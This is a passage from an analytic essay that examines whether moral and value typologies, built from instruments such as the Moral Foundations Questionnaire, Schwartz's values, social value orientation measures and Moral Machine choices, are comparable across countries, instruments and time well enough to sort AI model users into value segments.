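
| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Number out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 6 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 13 |
| Authority | 16.7% | 19 |
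| Equality | 21.9% | 25 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 28 |
| Purity | 39.5% | 45 |

The alignment method's developers suggested that up to 25% non-invariance is acceptable. Five foundations pass, but one more non-invariant intercept would put loyalty over the limit, at 29 out of 114 (25.4%). The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a foundation that just failed would differ little from loyalty in practice.

Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries on purity. They attribute the problem mostly to Argentina, where all six purity intercepts were unusual, and Chile, where four were, but these two countries account for only ten of the 45 unusual purity intercepts. Leaving them out would not solve the problem, because the intercept for the item about treating the body as a temple was unusual in ten of the 19 countries.

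These results are much better than those for the original short form, but they support a narrower use than a typology needs. The alignment method allows for the unusual intercepts when it estimates each country's average on the factor, but a company that simply averages a user's six answers does not.

Purity is also the foundation on which countries differ most. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. If scores are normally distributed in each country, a cut-off at 3.5 would put about 86% of Egyptians but only 14% of Irish people in a "high purity" group. Much of this gap is probably real, since many items concern sexual restraint and the countries differ greatly in religion. Still, a worldwide "high purity" type would largely reflect nationality, and this is the scale on which national differences are hardest to interpret.

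These tests also can't detect a reluctance to choose high ratings if it affects every item equally, because it would not show up in the intercepts after alignment. This makes Japan's scores hard to interpret. Its average was the lowest of the 19 countries on every foundation except purity. Japanese respondents may care less about those five concerns, or they may be more reluctant to choose high ratings. A clustering algorithm given the raw scores could produce a "low on everything" type made up mostly of Japanese users.

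Like factor analysis, a test of invariance cannot reveal a concern that the questionnaire leaves out. *Foundations of morality in Iran* used interviews as well as questionnaires in six studies with 1,945 participants, and found evidence of an additional moral foundation, "Qeirat". Qeirat is roughly a protective sense of honour about one's family, partner and country.

### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

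Some researchers think that these tests reject useful measures. The main example is political scientist Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines support for autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice in public decisions. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart challenged the usual tests, and Rudnev (2016) disagreed with them in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*. The paper describes an attempt by Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer to test a related index across countries, in which their models failed to converge because the countries differed too much.

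*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) contains Welzel's full reply, in which he argues that internal coherence is the wrong standard. An index can have items that correlate differently in each country and still be strongly related to the outcomes that theory predicts. Welzel considers these "external linkages" better evidence that the index measures something real.

*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023; first published online in 2021) argues that differences in factor loadings between countries don't have to come from cultural differences in understanding, because the limits of the response scale can also produce them. A country whose average is close to the highest or lowest possible answer has little room for variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance for an average of *m* is (*m* − 1)(5 − *m*), which is 4 when the average is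 3 but only 0.76 when it is 4.8. Items that vary less also have smaller covariances, so a factor model can find different loadings even if people in different countries understand every question in the same way.

Meuleman and colleagues replied to Welzel and colleagues in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). The two groups disagree partly about what kind of measure the index is. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the components define the score, as food prices and rents define the cost of living, and they need not correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat value measures as formative. Meuleman and colleagues respond that Welzel's group does not justify this choice or consider how much harder it makes validation.

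Meuleman and colleagues also argue that validation against outside outcomes already assumes comparable scores. For example, suppose emancipative values were equally strong everywhere, but people in richer countries accepted divorce more readily because it was legal and common there. A question about divorce would then have a higher intercept in richer countries, which would raise their average scores and make the index correlate with national wealth. This correlation would look like an external linkage, even though it came entirely from the measurement problem.

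Welzel and two co-authors defended their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*. They used a mathematical proof and an empirical example of the effect of closed-ended scales to show that a failed test need not mean that people understood the questions differently. But this does not make the scores comparable, because if most people in a country choose the highest answer, the questionnaire cannot distinguish those who care a great deal from those who care even more.

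The dispute remains unresolved. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to measure the values of language models and reviews the arguments on both sides. It lists Funder and Gardiner (2024), Kusano and colleagues, and several others among those who consider strict invariance too restrictive. It also reports Sokolov's finding that the emancipative values index lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones. Only the index's "choice" component, which concerns matters such as abortion and divorce, was comparable between countries.

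### What classifying individuals requires

Welzel's external linkages mostly concern countries, and a measure can be good enough to compare countries while mislabelling many people. Suppose that countries' true averages on the factor have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 0.35 on a scale with loadings of 0.7. Suppose also that their biases have a standard deviation of 0.2, the size of the bias in country B, and are unrelated to their true values. Measured and true averages would then correlate at 0.35 / √(0.35² + 0.2²), or 0.87, and the index would predict national outcomes well. But in a country with a bias of 0.2, the bias would put up to one person in ten on the wrong side of a cut-off.

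The objections to strict invariance therefore offer little support for sorting users, though they may justify using an imperfect index to study why some countries are more democratic than others. An assistant that changes its advice because of a user's label depends on that user's own score, so the conditions that Meuleman and colleagues defend are more relevant in this case.

Scalar invariance is enough for comparing country averages, but treating individual users equally also requires roughly equal error variances. Suppose that countries A and B have equal loadings and intercepts, but each item's error variance is 0.51 in country A and 1 in country B, where the translations are vague. The averages are equal, and a cut-off at zero puts exactly half of each country in the "high" group. But the cut-off misclassifies about 15% of people in country A and 20% in country B.

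Latent classes have a different form of the same problem. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, explain that a typology has full invariance when every group has the same number of classes and each class has the same response probabilities across groups. Partial invariance allows some of these probabilities to differ, but Rudnev and colleagues note that nobody has established how many can differ before class membership becomes biased.

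In the earlier example of two equally common classes, someone who chose the caring option 4 times in 6 had a 0.80 probability of belonging to the first class. Suppose that in another country the second class chooses the caring option with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. Someone there who made the same choices would have only a 0.51 probability of belonging to the first class. A system that kept using the original probabilities would still assign that person to the first class with 80% confidence.

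A company could instead use a separate cut-off for each country, such as the local median. This would correct the error in the worked example. But if people in country B really did feel more duty, it would hide that difference by putting half of each country in the "high" group. The company would also have to decide which country's cut-off applies to a user who grew up in Egypt, lives in Ireland and writes in English, and neither may be right for that person.

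The company might also give its assistant the same questionnaire as the users, to check whether the version for "family and tradition" scores high on tradition. This assumes that the questionnaire works the same way for people and language models. Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Some items were reversed, so someone who agreed with the ordinary items should have disagreed with the reversed ones. People's average answers to the two kinds of items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, but the models' correlated at +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A high tradition score could therefore show only that the model tends to agree with statements.

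### Whether the same types recur across Europe

Finding the same types in many countries would be encouraging, even if individual items work differently across cultures. In the best-known attempt, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt applied latent class analysis to European Social Survey data from Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. They found six classes among 61,299 people from 33 countries.

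| Class | Share of Europeans | Typical priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Openness to change and concern for others |
| 2 | 9% | Very strong preference for conservation, and strong concern for others |
| 3 | 15% | Strongest preference for concern for others over self-interest |
| 4 | 38% | Weak preferences overall |
| 5 | 23% | Moderate preference for conservation and for concern for others |
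| 6 | 5% | Openness to change and self-interest |

All six classes appeared in every country, but their sizes varied widely. Class 3 included 36% of people in France and 4% in Russia. Classes 1 and 3 together made up 45% of the population in the Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, compared with 16% in the Mediterranean countries and 12% in the post-communist ones.

The probability that a person belongs to a class depends partly on the size of that class in their country, so the same answers can indicate different classes in different countries. If someone's answers are ten times as probable in class 3 as in the other classes combined, the probability that they belong to class 3 is 0.85 in France but 0.29 in Russia.

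This calculation assumes that class 3 is the same in both countries, which the analysis did not establish. Magun and colleagues pooled everyone's answers before looking for classes, and say they did not need to check invariance across countries because they wanted a classification for Europe as a whole. That is reasonable for describing Europe, but the third premise needs evidence that the classes are the same across countries, and pooling the answers assumes that they are.

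Every country would also contain members of all classes if there were no types. Suppose that people differ on a single continuous value, and that one country's average is 0.5 standard deviations above the European average while another's is 0.5 below. A researcher divides the scale into three ranges, cutting it 0.61 standard deviations above and below the European average. The first country then has about 13% of its people in the lowest range, 41% in the middle and 46% in the highest, and the second has the reverse. All three "types" appear in both countries, in different proportions, because the countries' distributions overlap. Fitting the classes separately in each country would be a better test, since the method would no longer force the countries to share them.

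Some of the classes may also reflect how people use the rating scale. Magun and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all of their answers, which corrects for a habit of rating everything highly but not for a habit of using only a narrow part of the scale. They say that class 2 and class 4 probably have distinct response styles, with large differences between ratings in class 2 and small ones in class 4. They argue that the answers still contain real information about values, because people within and between the classes differ in which values they rate above their own average. Even so, an assistant could learn little from a label that covers 38% of Europeans and mainly indicates weak preferences.

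A later analysis by the same team found a different number of classes. *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2016) covered 29 countries and found five classes, and most of the countries were likely to have members of all five. Rudnev and colleagues call one class "growth values", because its members favour both openness to change and concern for others. The other four are strong and weak versions of a "social focus" and a "personal focus". People with a social focus put more weight on tradition, security and other people, and those with a personal focus on independence and success.

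Four of the five classes therefore lie along one dimension, from a strong social focus through two weaker positions to a strong personal focus. We would expect this if the model had divided a continuum into ranges. The earlier six classes showed a similar pattern. When Magun and colleagues plotted the class averages on Schwartz's two dimensions, four of the six fell roughly along a diagonal line.

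Schmidt and colleagues, who chose eight clusters, say that many latent class studies have found three to five. According to Magun and colleagues, Lee and co-authors found four clusters in several American and Chinese samples, which is some evidence that similar groups can appear in very different cultures. But Rudnev and colleagues note that no one had tested whether that typology would reappear with another version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

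*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes the same diversity without assigning people to types. It identifies a few extreme patterns of values and treats each person as a mixture of them. People who resemble each extreme live in every member state of the European Union, and values differ more within countries than between them. This supports the idea that a few patterns can summarise European values, but the mixtures are closer to continuous profiles than to distinct groups.

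### Clusters of countries are not clusters of people

The Moral Machine experiment also produced three widely reported clusters, but of countries. In 2018 it grouped 130 countries as Western, Eastern or Southern according to their participants' average choices. Countries in the Eastern cluster, for instance, had a weaker average preference for sparing the young over the old. The clustering algorithm received only one set of averages for each country, so it could not detect groups of people within a country.

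A difference between averages can matter for national policy but be of little use for predicting one person's preferences. Suppose people are grouped by home country into two equally large clusters, and the clusters' average preference for sparing the young differs by 0.5 standard deviations. About 31% of people in the higher-scoring cluster would still fall below the other cluster's average. Cluster membership would explain only about 6% of the variation in this preference.

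How well a person's country predicts their values depends on which values are measured. Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them. Magun and colleagues report the opposite for Schwartz's values in Europe, where country averages differ little compared with the variation among individuals, and the countries' populations overlap heavily.

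Relationships between countries also need not hold between individuals. In the six-class analysis, the combined share of classes 1 and 3 correlated at 0.85 with national income per person. This does not show that richer people within a country are more likely to belong to those classes. Similarly, an assistant that knows a user lives in a Southern-cluster country knows something about the average participant there, but very little about whether this user would move an ageing father into a care home.

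## Whether value types survive a change of instrument

A company that builds its value types from a long questionnaire is unlikely to give that questionnaire to every new user. It will probably sort new users by a few quick choices, or by what they have already told the assistant. Either method works only if it gives people the same label the questionnaire would, such as "family and tradition". This is the fourth premise of the argument for segmentation.

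### Correlated scores and matching labels

Two instruments can agree in three ways. People's scores on them can correlate, the instruments can yield types with similar profiles and sizes, and they can assign the same person to the same type. Segmentation needs the third kind of agreement, and correlated scores are weak evidence of it.

Suppose two questionnaires measure family duty, and each labels the higher-scoring half of people "family and tradition" and the lower-scoring half "independence". If the two scores are normally distributed and correlate at *r*, the share of people who get the same label from both is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

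| Correlation between the scores | People with the same label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Agreement falls further when types combine several values. If a typology splits people on two unrelated values, and the instruments correlate at 0.65 on each, only about 53% of people land in the same one of the four types. Different cut-offs also reduce agreement, even when the instruments correlate perfectly. If one questionnaire gives the "family and tradition" label to the top 50% and the other to the top 30%, one person in five gets the label from only one of them.

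*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) compared three measures of how people divide money between themselves and someone else. The researchers recruited 56 people for three sessions, a week apart. Two of the measures, the Ring Measure and the Slider Measure, give continuous scores, which had an average correlation of 0.65. The researchers considered this strong evidence that both measure the same thing, yet the two measures put only 75% of people in the same type.

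Some of this disagreement is noise that would appear even with the same instrument. The third measure, the Triple Dominance Measure, matched the Slider Measure for 74% of people, but it matched its own result from a week earlier for only 70%. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small, but they show why a comparison of two instruments also needs people who take the same one twice.

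### The same people on two measures of generosity

*Wherefore art thou competitors* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compared the Triple Dominance and Slider Measures in a much larger sample of 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure has nine questions, each with three ways to divide points between oneself and another person. One offers 480 each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Someone who makes at least six choices of the same kind counts as a prosocial, an individualist or a competitor. The Slider Measure has six questions, each with nine splits, and combines the answers into a single score, which fixed cut-offs sort into the same three types. Neither measure therefore relies on a latent class model.

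The Triple Dominance Measure left 1,349 people without a type because their choices were too mixed. The table shows how the two measures sorted the other 6,672.

| Type on the Slider Measure | Prosocial on Triple Dominance | Individualist on Triple Dominance | Competitor on Triple Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| Individualist | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| Competitor | 13 | 13 | 166 |

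The measures agreed on 69.6% of these people. With types of these sizes, they would agree on 44% by chance, and Liu and colleagues estimate that agreement could reach at most about 80%, because people answer inconsistently when they take the same measure twice. If we include the people whom the Triple Dominance Measure could not classify, only 58% of participants got the same type from both measures.

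The share of prosocials was nearly the same on both measures, at 54% and 56%. But 22% of people were prosocial on only one measure, and the shares were similar because changes in each direction mostly cancelled out.

Competitors want to be ahead of the other person. Of those identified by the Triple Dominance Measure, only 18% were also competitors on the Slider Measure, and 58% were classified as individualists. The Slider Measure's options explain much of this change. One question ranges from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. Competitors and individualists both want the first split, and their average scores on this question were almost identical (13.2 and 13.8). Another question fixes one's own payoff at 85 and varies the other person's from 15 to 85. On that question, competitors averaged −0.9 and individualists 29.8. Four of the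 six questions cannot separate the two types clearly, so averaging over all six fails to identify most competitors.

Agreement also varied by country, from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland. A company that checked its short quiz against the full questionnaire only in Switzerland would overestimate how well the quiz works elsewhere.

On both measures, prosocials nevertheless trusted others more than individualists and competitors did, and more often left the next person a choice of products. The continuous Slider score fitted these outcomes better than either set of types did.

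### What each format makes a person reveal

Both measures in that study ask people to divide points, but instruments can differ much more, as four ways of asking about the father and the care home show.

| Format | Example | What the answer reveals | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How important is it to look after ageing parents, from 1 to 5? | How strongly the person feels about each value | A habit of agreeing, or of rating everything alike |
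| Forced choice | Which matters more, looking after parents or pursuing a career? | Which value comes first | No way to express a tie |
| Best-worst scaling | Which of these four values matters most to you, and which least? | The order of most values in the set | No way to express a tie, and the order of the list |
| Vignette | Should this person move their father into a care home to take a job abroad? | How the person applies values to a case | Details of the case, such as how good the home is |

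Best-worst scaling is more efficient than asking about every pair. Choosing the most and least important of four values settles five of the six pairs they form, leaving open only the order of the two in the middle.

A change of format can also change which people look alike. Suppose one user rates duty 5 and independence 4, while another rates them 2 and 1. A typology based on ratings may separate these users, but both would pick duty if asked to choose between the two values. Two other users might rate both values 5 but choose differently. A clustering algorithm could therefore group the same four people differently in each format, even if they all answered honestly.

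In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) tested whether people stay in the same latent class when the question format changes. They asked 5,492 members of a Dutch survey panel about 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay and the chance to use initiative. In one format, people rated the aspects from 1 to 5. In the other, a close relative of best-worst scaling, they picked the three most important aspects in order, and then the least important. Everyone answered twice, at least two months apart, and the researchers randomly assigned people to keep the same format or switch.

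The rankings produced three classes: "intrinsic" (interesting and responsible work), "extrinsic" (pay, hours and security) and "social". The ratings also produced intrinsic and extrinsic classes, plus a "people" class and a class of people who rated everything about the same. The published estimates imply that the following shares of people stayed in the intrinsic and extrinsic classes across the two formats.

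| First format, then second | Stayed in the intrinsic class | Stayed in the extrinsic class |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, then ranking | 79% | 90% |
| Ranking, then rating | 48% | 63% |
| Rating, then rating | 62% | 80% |
| Rating, then ranking | 71% | 71% |

People who started with rankings were much less likely to keep their class if they then switched to ratings. Most of those who left the intrinsic class moved to the "people" class, which the rankings did not produce. For people who started with ratings, switching made little difference on average, partly because the rankings had fewer classes to move to.

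Moors and colleagues call the consistency surprisingly high. This is fair for the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic values, since fewer than 4% of those who switched formats moved from one of these classes to the other. But the remaining classes did not carry over. Among respondents in the "people" class when they rated, 27% of one group and 11% of the other were in the "social" class when they ranked, compared with 25% and 19% of everyone in those groups. A designer who matched these two classes by their similar names would do no better than chance. Respondents who rated everything alike were spread across all three ranking classes roughly in proportion to class size, so this "type" existed only in the ratings.

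These estimates are also corrected for classification error, so they describe how the underlying classes overlap. The labels a company assigned to users would match less often.

We found no comparable test for types that researchers build from the MFQ or Schwartz's values. The fourth premise therefore lacks direct evidence for moral value types, and the results for work values and for how people divide money suggest that designers should not assume it. A suitable test would give the same people the MFQ-2 and a set of moral vignettes, sort them into types separately on each, and count how many people get matching types. Other participants should take the same instrument twice, as in the Dutch study, to show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

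### A missing option in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 40 million decisions about whom an autonomous vehicle should spare. Each decision had only two options, so a participant who thought the car should ignore age or gender could not say so. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how much this mattered by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and the UK to one of two versions of a simpler survey. In the first, people had to choose, for example, whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse. The second added the option of treating both groups equally.

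When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so only about 2% of people in either group would reject equal treatment if they could choose it. At least 85% of people would therefore save women under the first version and choose equality under the second. If these people had chosen at random when forced to choose, only about half of all participants would have saved women. The forced choices therefore reflect a real leaning, but most people do not want the car to act on it.

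In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The two unequal options mentioned killing and the equal one did not, although it could just as accurately have been "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study of 843 Americans, where the equal option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in that study on half of the questions. But 92.6% still chose equality for gender, 88.8% for physical fitness and 84.7% for social status. The main exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people.

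The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After making their choices, these users set a slider for each characteristic, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equality was the most common answer for gender and fitness, on which the original choices had shown only weak preferences. The sliders and choices clearly disagreed only on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in their choices but equality on the slider. On age, users still favoured the young on the slider, whereas about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices.

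Even on the more favourable reading, clusters drawn from forced choices cannot include a type that wants equal treatment. A user who wants cars to favour women and one who wants them to ignore gender would both choose to save the woman, so they could end up in the same cluster. The Moral Machine's country clusters have the same limitation. Neither side reports how many individuals would change type if the options changed, because Bigman and Gray gave each person only one version and the slider results show only totals.

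### Several values in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows mathematically that choices between two options can completely hide values that concern the overall pattern of decisions, such as equality, no matter how many choices a person makes.

Suppose someone has to say how to divide two equally useful goods between Ana and Ben. A person who cares about equality wants them to have one each. Asked about the first good alone, this person would favour Ana if Ben were getting the second, and Ben if Ana were. The question doesn't specify who gets the second good, so the two considerations cancel out, and the same happens when the question is about the second good alone.

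Now suppose that Ana is the person's sister, and that they put 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on family. Equality cancels out of both answers, so family decides them, and the person picks Ana each time. A system that learns from these answers will conclude that only family matters and give Ana both goods. Score each outcome from 0 to 1 on both values, with one good each counting as half of what family loyalty asks for:

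- One good each scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Both goods for Ana scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

A typology built from such choices would give a strong egalitarian the label "family". Flanigan and Si prove that no analysis of the choices can recover how much weight a person gives to equality in cases like this. They assume that people consider each question in isolation and give no special weight to any particular pattern of decisions elsewhere. A real person might remember giving the first good to Ana and so give the second to Ben, which would leave some evidence that they value equality.

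Equal treatment of similar people can be hidden in the same way. A car that saves a woman rather than a man in one crash may still be treating them equally, if it would save the man when their positions were reversed.

Forced choices can also misrepresent values that do apply to one case at a time, because people may be torn between those values. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when they were torn or indifferent. Some flipped a coin, some followed the most important priority that favoured one of the options, and some chose the option most like themselves. The learning system treated these answers as ordinary noise, and its estimates of the priorities' weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its recommended decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but the worst single decisions lost 17% to 39%.

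Errors in the weights matter more for a typology because it groups people by those weights. The simulated people who fell back on their top priority seemed to give it 0.13 more weight than they did, on a scale where the five weights add up to 1. Forced choices could therefore make people with mixed values look like purer types than they are.

Letting people answer "undecided" reduced error considerably in the simulations. In one mid-range setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions. Asking people to say whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing, so a single "undecided" button would be enough. But the simulations assumed that people report indecision accurately, and real users might press the button to save effort.

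Genuine indecision seems common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each compared three pairs of patients who needed a kidney, and 18 of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once. Someone who asks an assistant about the father and the care home is probably torn too, so a label based on forced choices may be least reliable for the users who most want advice.

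## Whether value types last over time

A company might sort a user into "family and tradition" in January and still rely on that label in November, when the user asks about the father and the care home. The fifth premise of the argument for segmentation is that the label still fits. Types can recur and even keep their sizes while people move between them, as with the Swiss types for sharing money, so a company that keeps users in a segment needs evidence that individual users stay in the same type.

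### Five classes in three European surveys

The best evidence that the types themselves recur comes from Rudnev and colleagues, who looked for their five European classes in the 2008, 2010 and 2012 rounds of the European Social Survey. The three rounds included 155,467 respondents from 32 countries, 22 of which took part in all three.

Testing whether value types last over time means comparing survey rounds instead of countries. Full invariance requires all of the response probabilities to be equal across rounds, and partial invariance requires some of them to be. Configural invariance is weaker and requires only that every round has the same number of classes, with similar patterns of answers. For example, members of the "growth values" class had an 85% chance of saying that they resembled someone who wants equal treatment and opportunities for everyone. Under configural invariance, that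 chance could be 78% in another round if the growth class still differed from the others in the same way.

Any of these levels can also hold for only some classes. A researcher who cares only about the growth class can compare its size across rounds if that class's response probabilities stay the same.

Rudnev and colleagues first fitted models with one to ten classes to each round separately. The AIC and BIC kept improving with more classes, so they gave no clear stopping point. The researchers then tested whether each extra class improved the fit significantly. In all three rounds, a fifth class did, but a sixth did not. The answer patterns of matching classes correlated at 0.976 to 0.997 between rounds, which is strong evidence of configural invariance.

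Full invariance failed, and the case for partial invariance is weaker than Rudnev and colleagues suggest. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit, rejected partial invariance. The researchers reply that the test rejects even trivial differences in a sample this large, and that partial invariance raised the AIC by only 0.02% and the BIC by 0.01%. But these percentages are small mainly because both criteria grow with the number of respondents and were above 8.7 million here. The usual comparison is of absolute differences, and the model without the equality constraints was better by 1,827 points on the AIC and 752 on the BIC. A better defence is that about 96% of the estimated differences between rounds correspond to a change of no more than 10 percentage points in a response probability.

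The classes also stayed about the same size. The growth class made up 15% to 16% of the population in each round, and no class grew or shrank by more than about 3 percentage points. Within countries, a class's share changed by 4 points on average, and by more than 10 points in only 8 of 160 comparisons. Because the growth class is larger in richer countries, the financial crisis could have reduced it. Its share fell slightly in 9 of the 22 countries, rose in 2, and went up and down in the rest.

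Rudnev and colleagues show that their five classes were not an accident of one sample. They conclude that the typology reflects the natural structure of European societies, but a continuum of values that stayed the same from 2008 to 2012 would also produce the same five classes each time.

The survey also interviews different people in each round, so it cannot show whether anyone stayed in the same class. If Europeans had moved at random among classes of these sizes, only about 21% would have been in the same class in two given rounds, but the results would have looked the same as if everyone had stayed. *Aggregate Stability and Individual-Level Flux in Mass Belief Systems* (1985), which uses other measures of value priorities, reports remarkably high stability in the population but only modest stability in individuals.

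### How many people cross a boundary

Researchers usually report stability as a retest correlation, *r*, between people's scores on two occasions. The earlier formula for how often two questionnaires give people the same label also applies to one questionnaire used twice. If a company splits users at the median and scores are normally distributed, the share who switch sides when they answer again is the remainder, which simplifies to:

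share who switch = arccos(*r*)/π

The term arccos(*r*) is the angle whose cosine is *r*, so nobody switches when the correlation is 1, and half of all users switch when it is 0. The table's last column applies to a four-type typology that splits people at the median on each of two unrelated values.

| Retest correlation | Switch sides on one value | Change type when there are four types |
|---|---|---|
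| 0.9 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56% |

Psychologists generally consider a retest correlation of 0.8 good, but at that level one user in five still gets the opposite label the second time.

Most of these users start close to the boundary. With a correlation of 0.8, someone who first scores 0.1 standard deviations above the median has a 45% chance of scoring below it the next time. The chance is 9% for someone who starts 1 standard deviation above and 0.4% for 2 standard deviations. A company could therefore keep labels much more safely for users with extreme scores. But about 20% of users score within 0.25 standard deviations of the median, and their labels would be little better than guesses a few months later.

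### Retests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Rehren's master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), collects three sets of retest data on the MFQ. One is from *Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019), which surveyed the same people three times. The table gives the range of correlations across the five foundations and the results of applying the formula above to them.

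| Data | People | Time between surveys | Retest correlations | Would switch at a median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | 137 | 30 days | 0.46 to 0.75 | 23% to 35% |
| Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 | 19% to 26% |
| Hatemi and colleagues, second to third survey | 127 | about 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 | 19% to 24% |
| Hatemi and colleagues, first to second survey | 127 | about 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 | 24% to 26% |

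Rehren calculated the correlations in the last two rows for individual statements and then averaged them. A score that combines several statements would normally be more stable, so those two rows may overstate the switching. Purity had the highest correlation in every row, but it is also the hardest foundation to compare across countries.

The correlations after 2.5 years were about as high as those after 37 days, whereas steady drift in people's moral concerns should have made them lower. This suggests that much of the difference between people's earlier and later answers comes from noise in how they answer on a given day, though the samples are too small and too different to be sure.

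Rehren also counted changes to individual answers in the data from Hatemi and colleagues. Depending on the foundation and the time between surveys, 34% to 51% of ratings changed, and 10% to 20% crossed the midpoint, for instance from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it.

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues found that individuals' moral foundations changed substantially over time, and found little evidence that the foundations are heritable. Haidt replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that their first survey of Australian twins had hardly measured the foundations at all. That survey used two questions per foundation, while the second used the 20-item version of the MFQ. Haidt helped develop the theory and so had a stake in the dispute, but he also had data from 28,596 people who had answered all the questions. In that sample,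 the two-question scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the scales in the 20-item version.

With these reliabilities, the expected correlation between the two surveys of the twins would have been only √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61, even if nobody's moral foundations had changed. At that correlation, 29% of people switch sides of a median split. Haidt is therefore right that the twin data cannot show that moral foundations are unstable. But a company that sorts new users with a couple of quick questions would have the same problem, and its labels would change often even if its users' values did not.

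Some of the changes may follow shifts in people's politics. *Ideology Justifies Morality* reports consistent evidence that people's ideology predicts their moral foundations. A user who moved to the left or right could therefore get a new moral label, although the panel data do not show how often this happens.

### Schwartz's values over several years

Schwartz's values appear to be less stable than the moral foundations, at least among young people. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations over three years from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for following rules. If the adolescents were split into high and low groups at the median, about 40% would change groups over that period on freedom of action and about 31% on following rules.

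The same study compared each adolescent's whole profile of values over time. The average stability was 0.66 for the full profile but 0.45 for the distinctive part, which leaves out the pattern that adolescents share. If nearly all of them put benevolence above power, for example, that ranking makes their profiles look stable but doesn't show how they differ. A typology depends on those differences, so the lower figure matters more.

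Two other panel studies found correlations near the top of the adolescents' range. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a secondary source, cites correlations of 0.58 to 0.60 over three years in New Zealand for the four broad groups of values, and an average of 0.57 over two years in Italy for the ten narrower ones. With correlations of this size, about 30% of people would switch groups if they were divided at the median each time.

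Noise probably does not explain all of this movement. Four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change* found that when a person's values change, conflicting values tend to move in opposite directions and compatible values in the same direction, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Unrelated errors on individual questions would not produce this pattern, though a passing mood that affected several answers might. In typologies that contrast opposite values, these opposite movements push a person towards the same type. For example, coming to care more about security and less about new experiences would both move someone towards the "conservation" type.

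### Movement between classes

A more direct test follows the same people and counts how many change class. Latent transition analysis does this by estimating the probability of moving from each class to each of the others. *Short-Term Dynamics* applied it to the study motivation of 232 Chinese undergraduates. The same three profiles appeared at three points in one semester, and their sizes changed by no more than about 7 percentage points. Yet only about 54% of the students stayed in the same profile, which shows that many people can change type even when the types themselves are stable. Motivation during a semester probably changes faster than values do, so the 54% is a poor estimate of how many people would keep the same value type.

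The closest evidence on values comes from the Zurich students who divided money and from the intrinsic and extrinsic classes in the Dutch survey of work values. In both studies, most people kept their type when they answered in the same format a few months later. There seems to be no comparable study of classes built from the MFQ or Schwartz's values, so the fifth premise has not been tested directly for the typologies designers are most likely to borrow.

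### The same kidney patients, different answers

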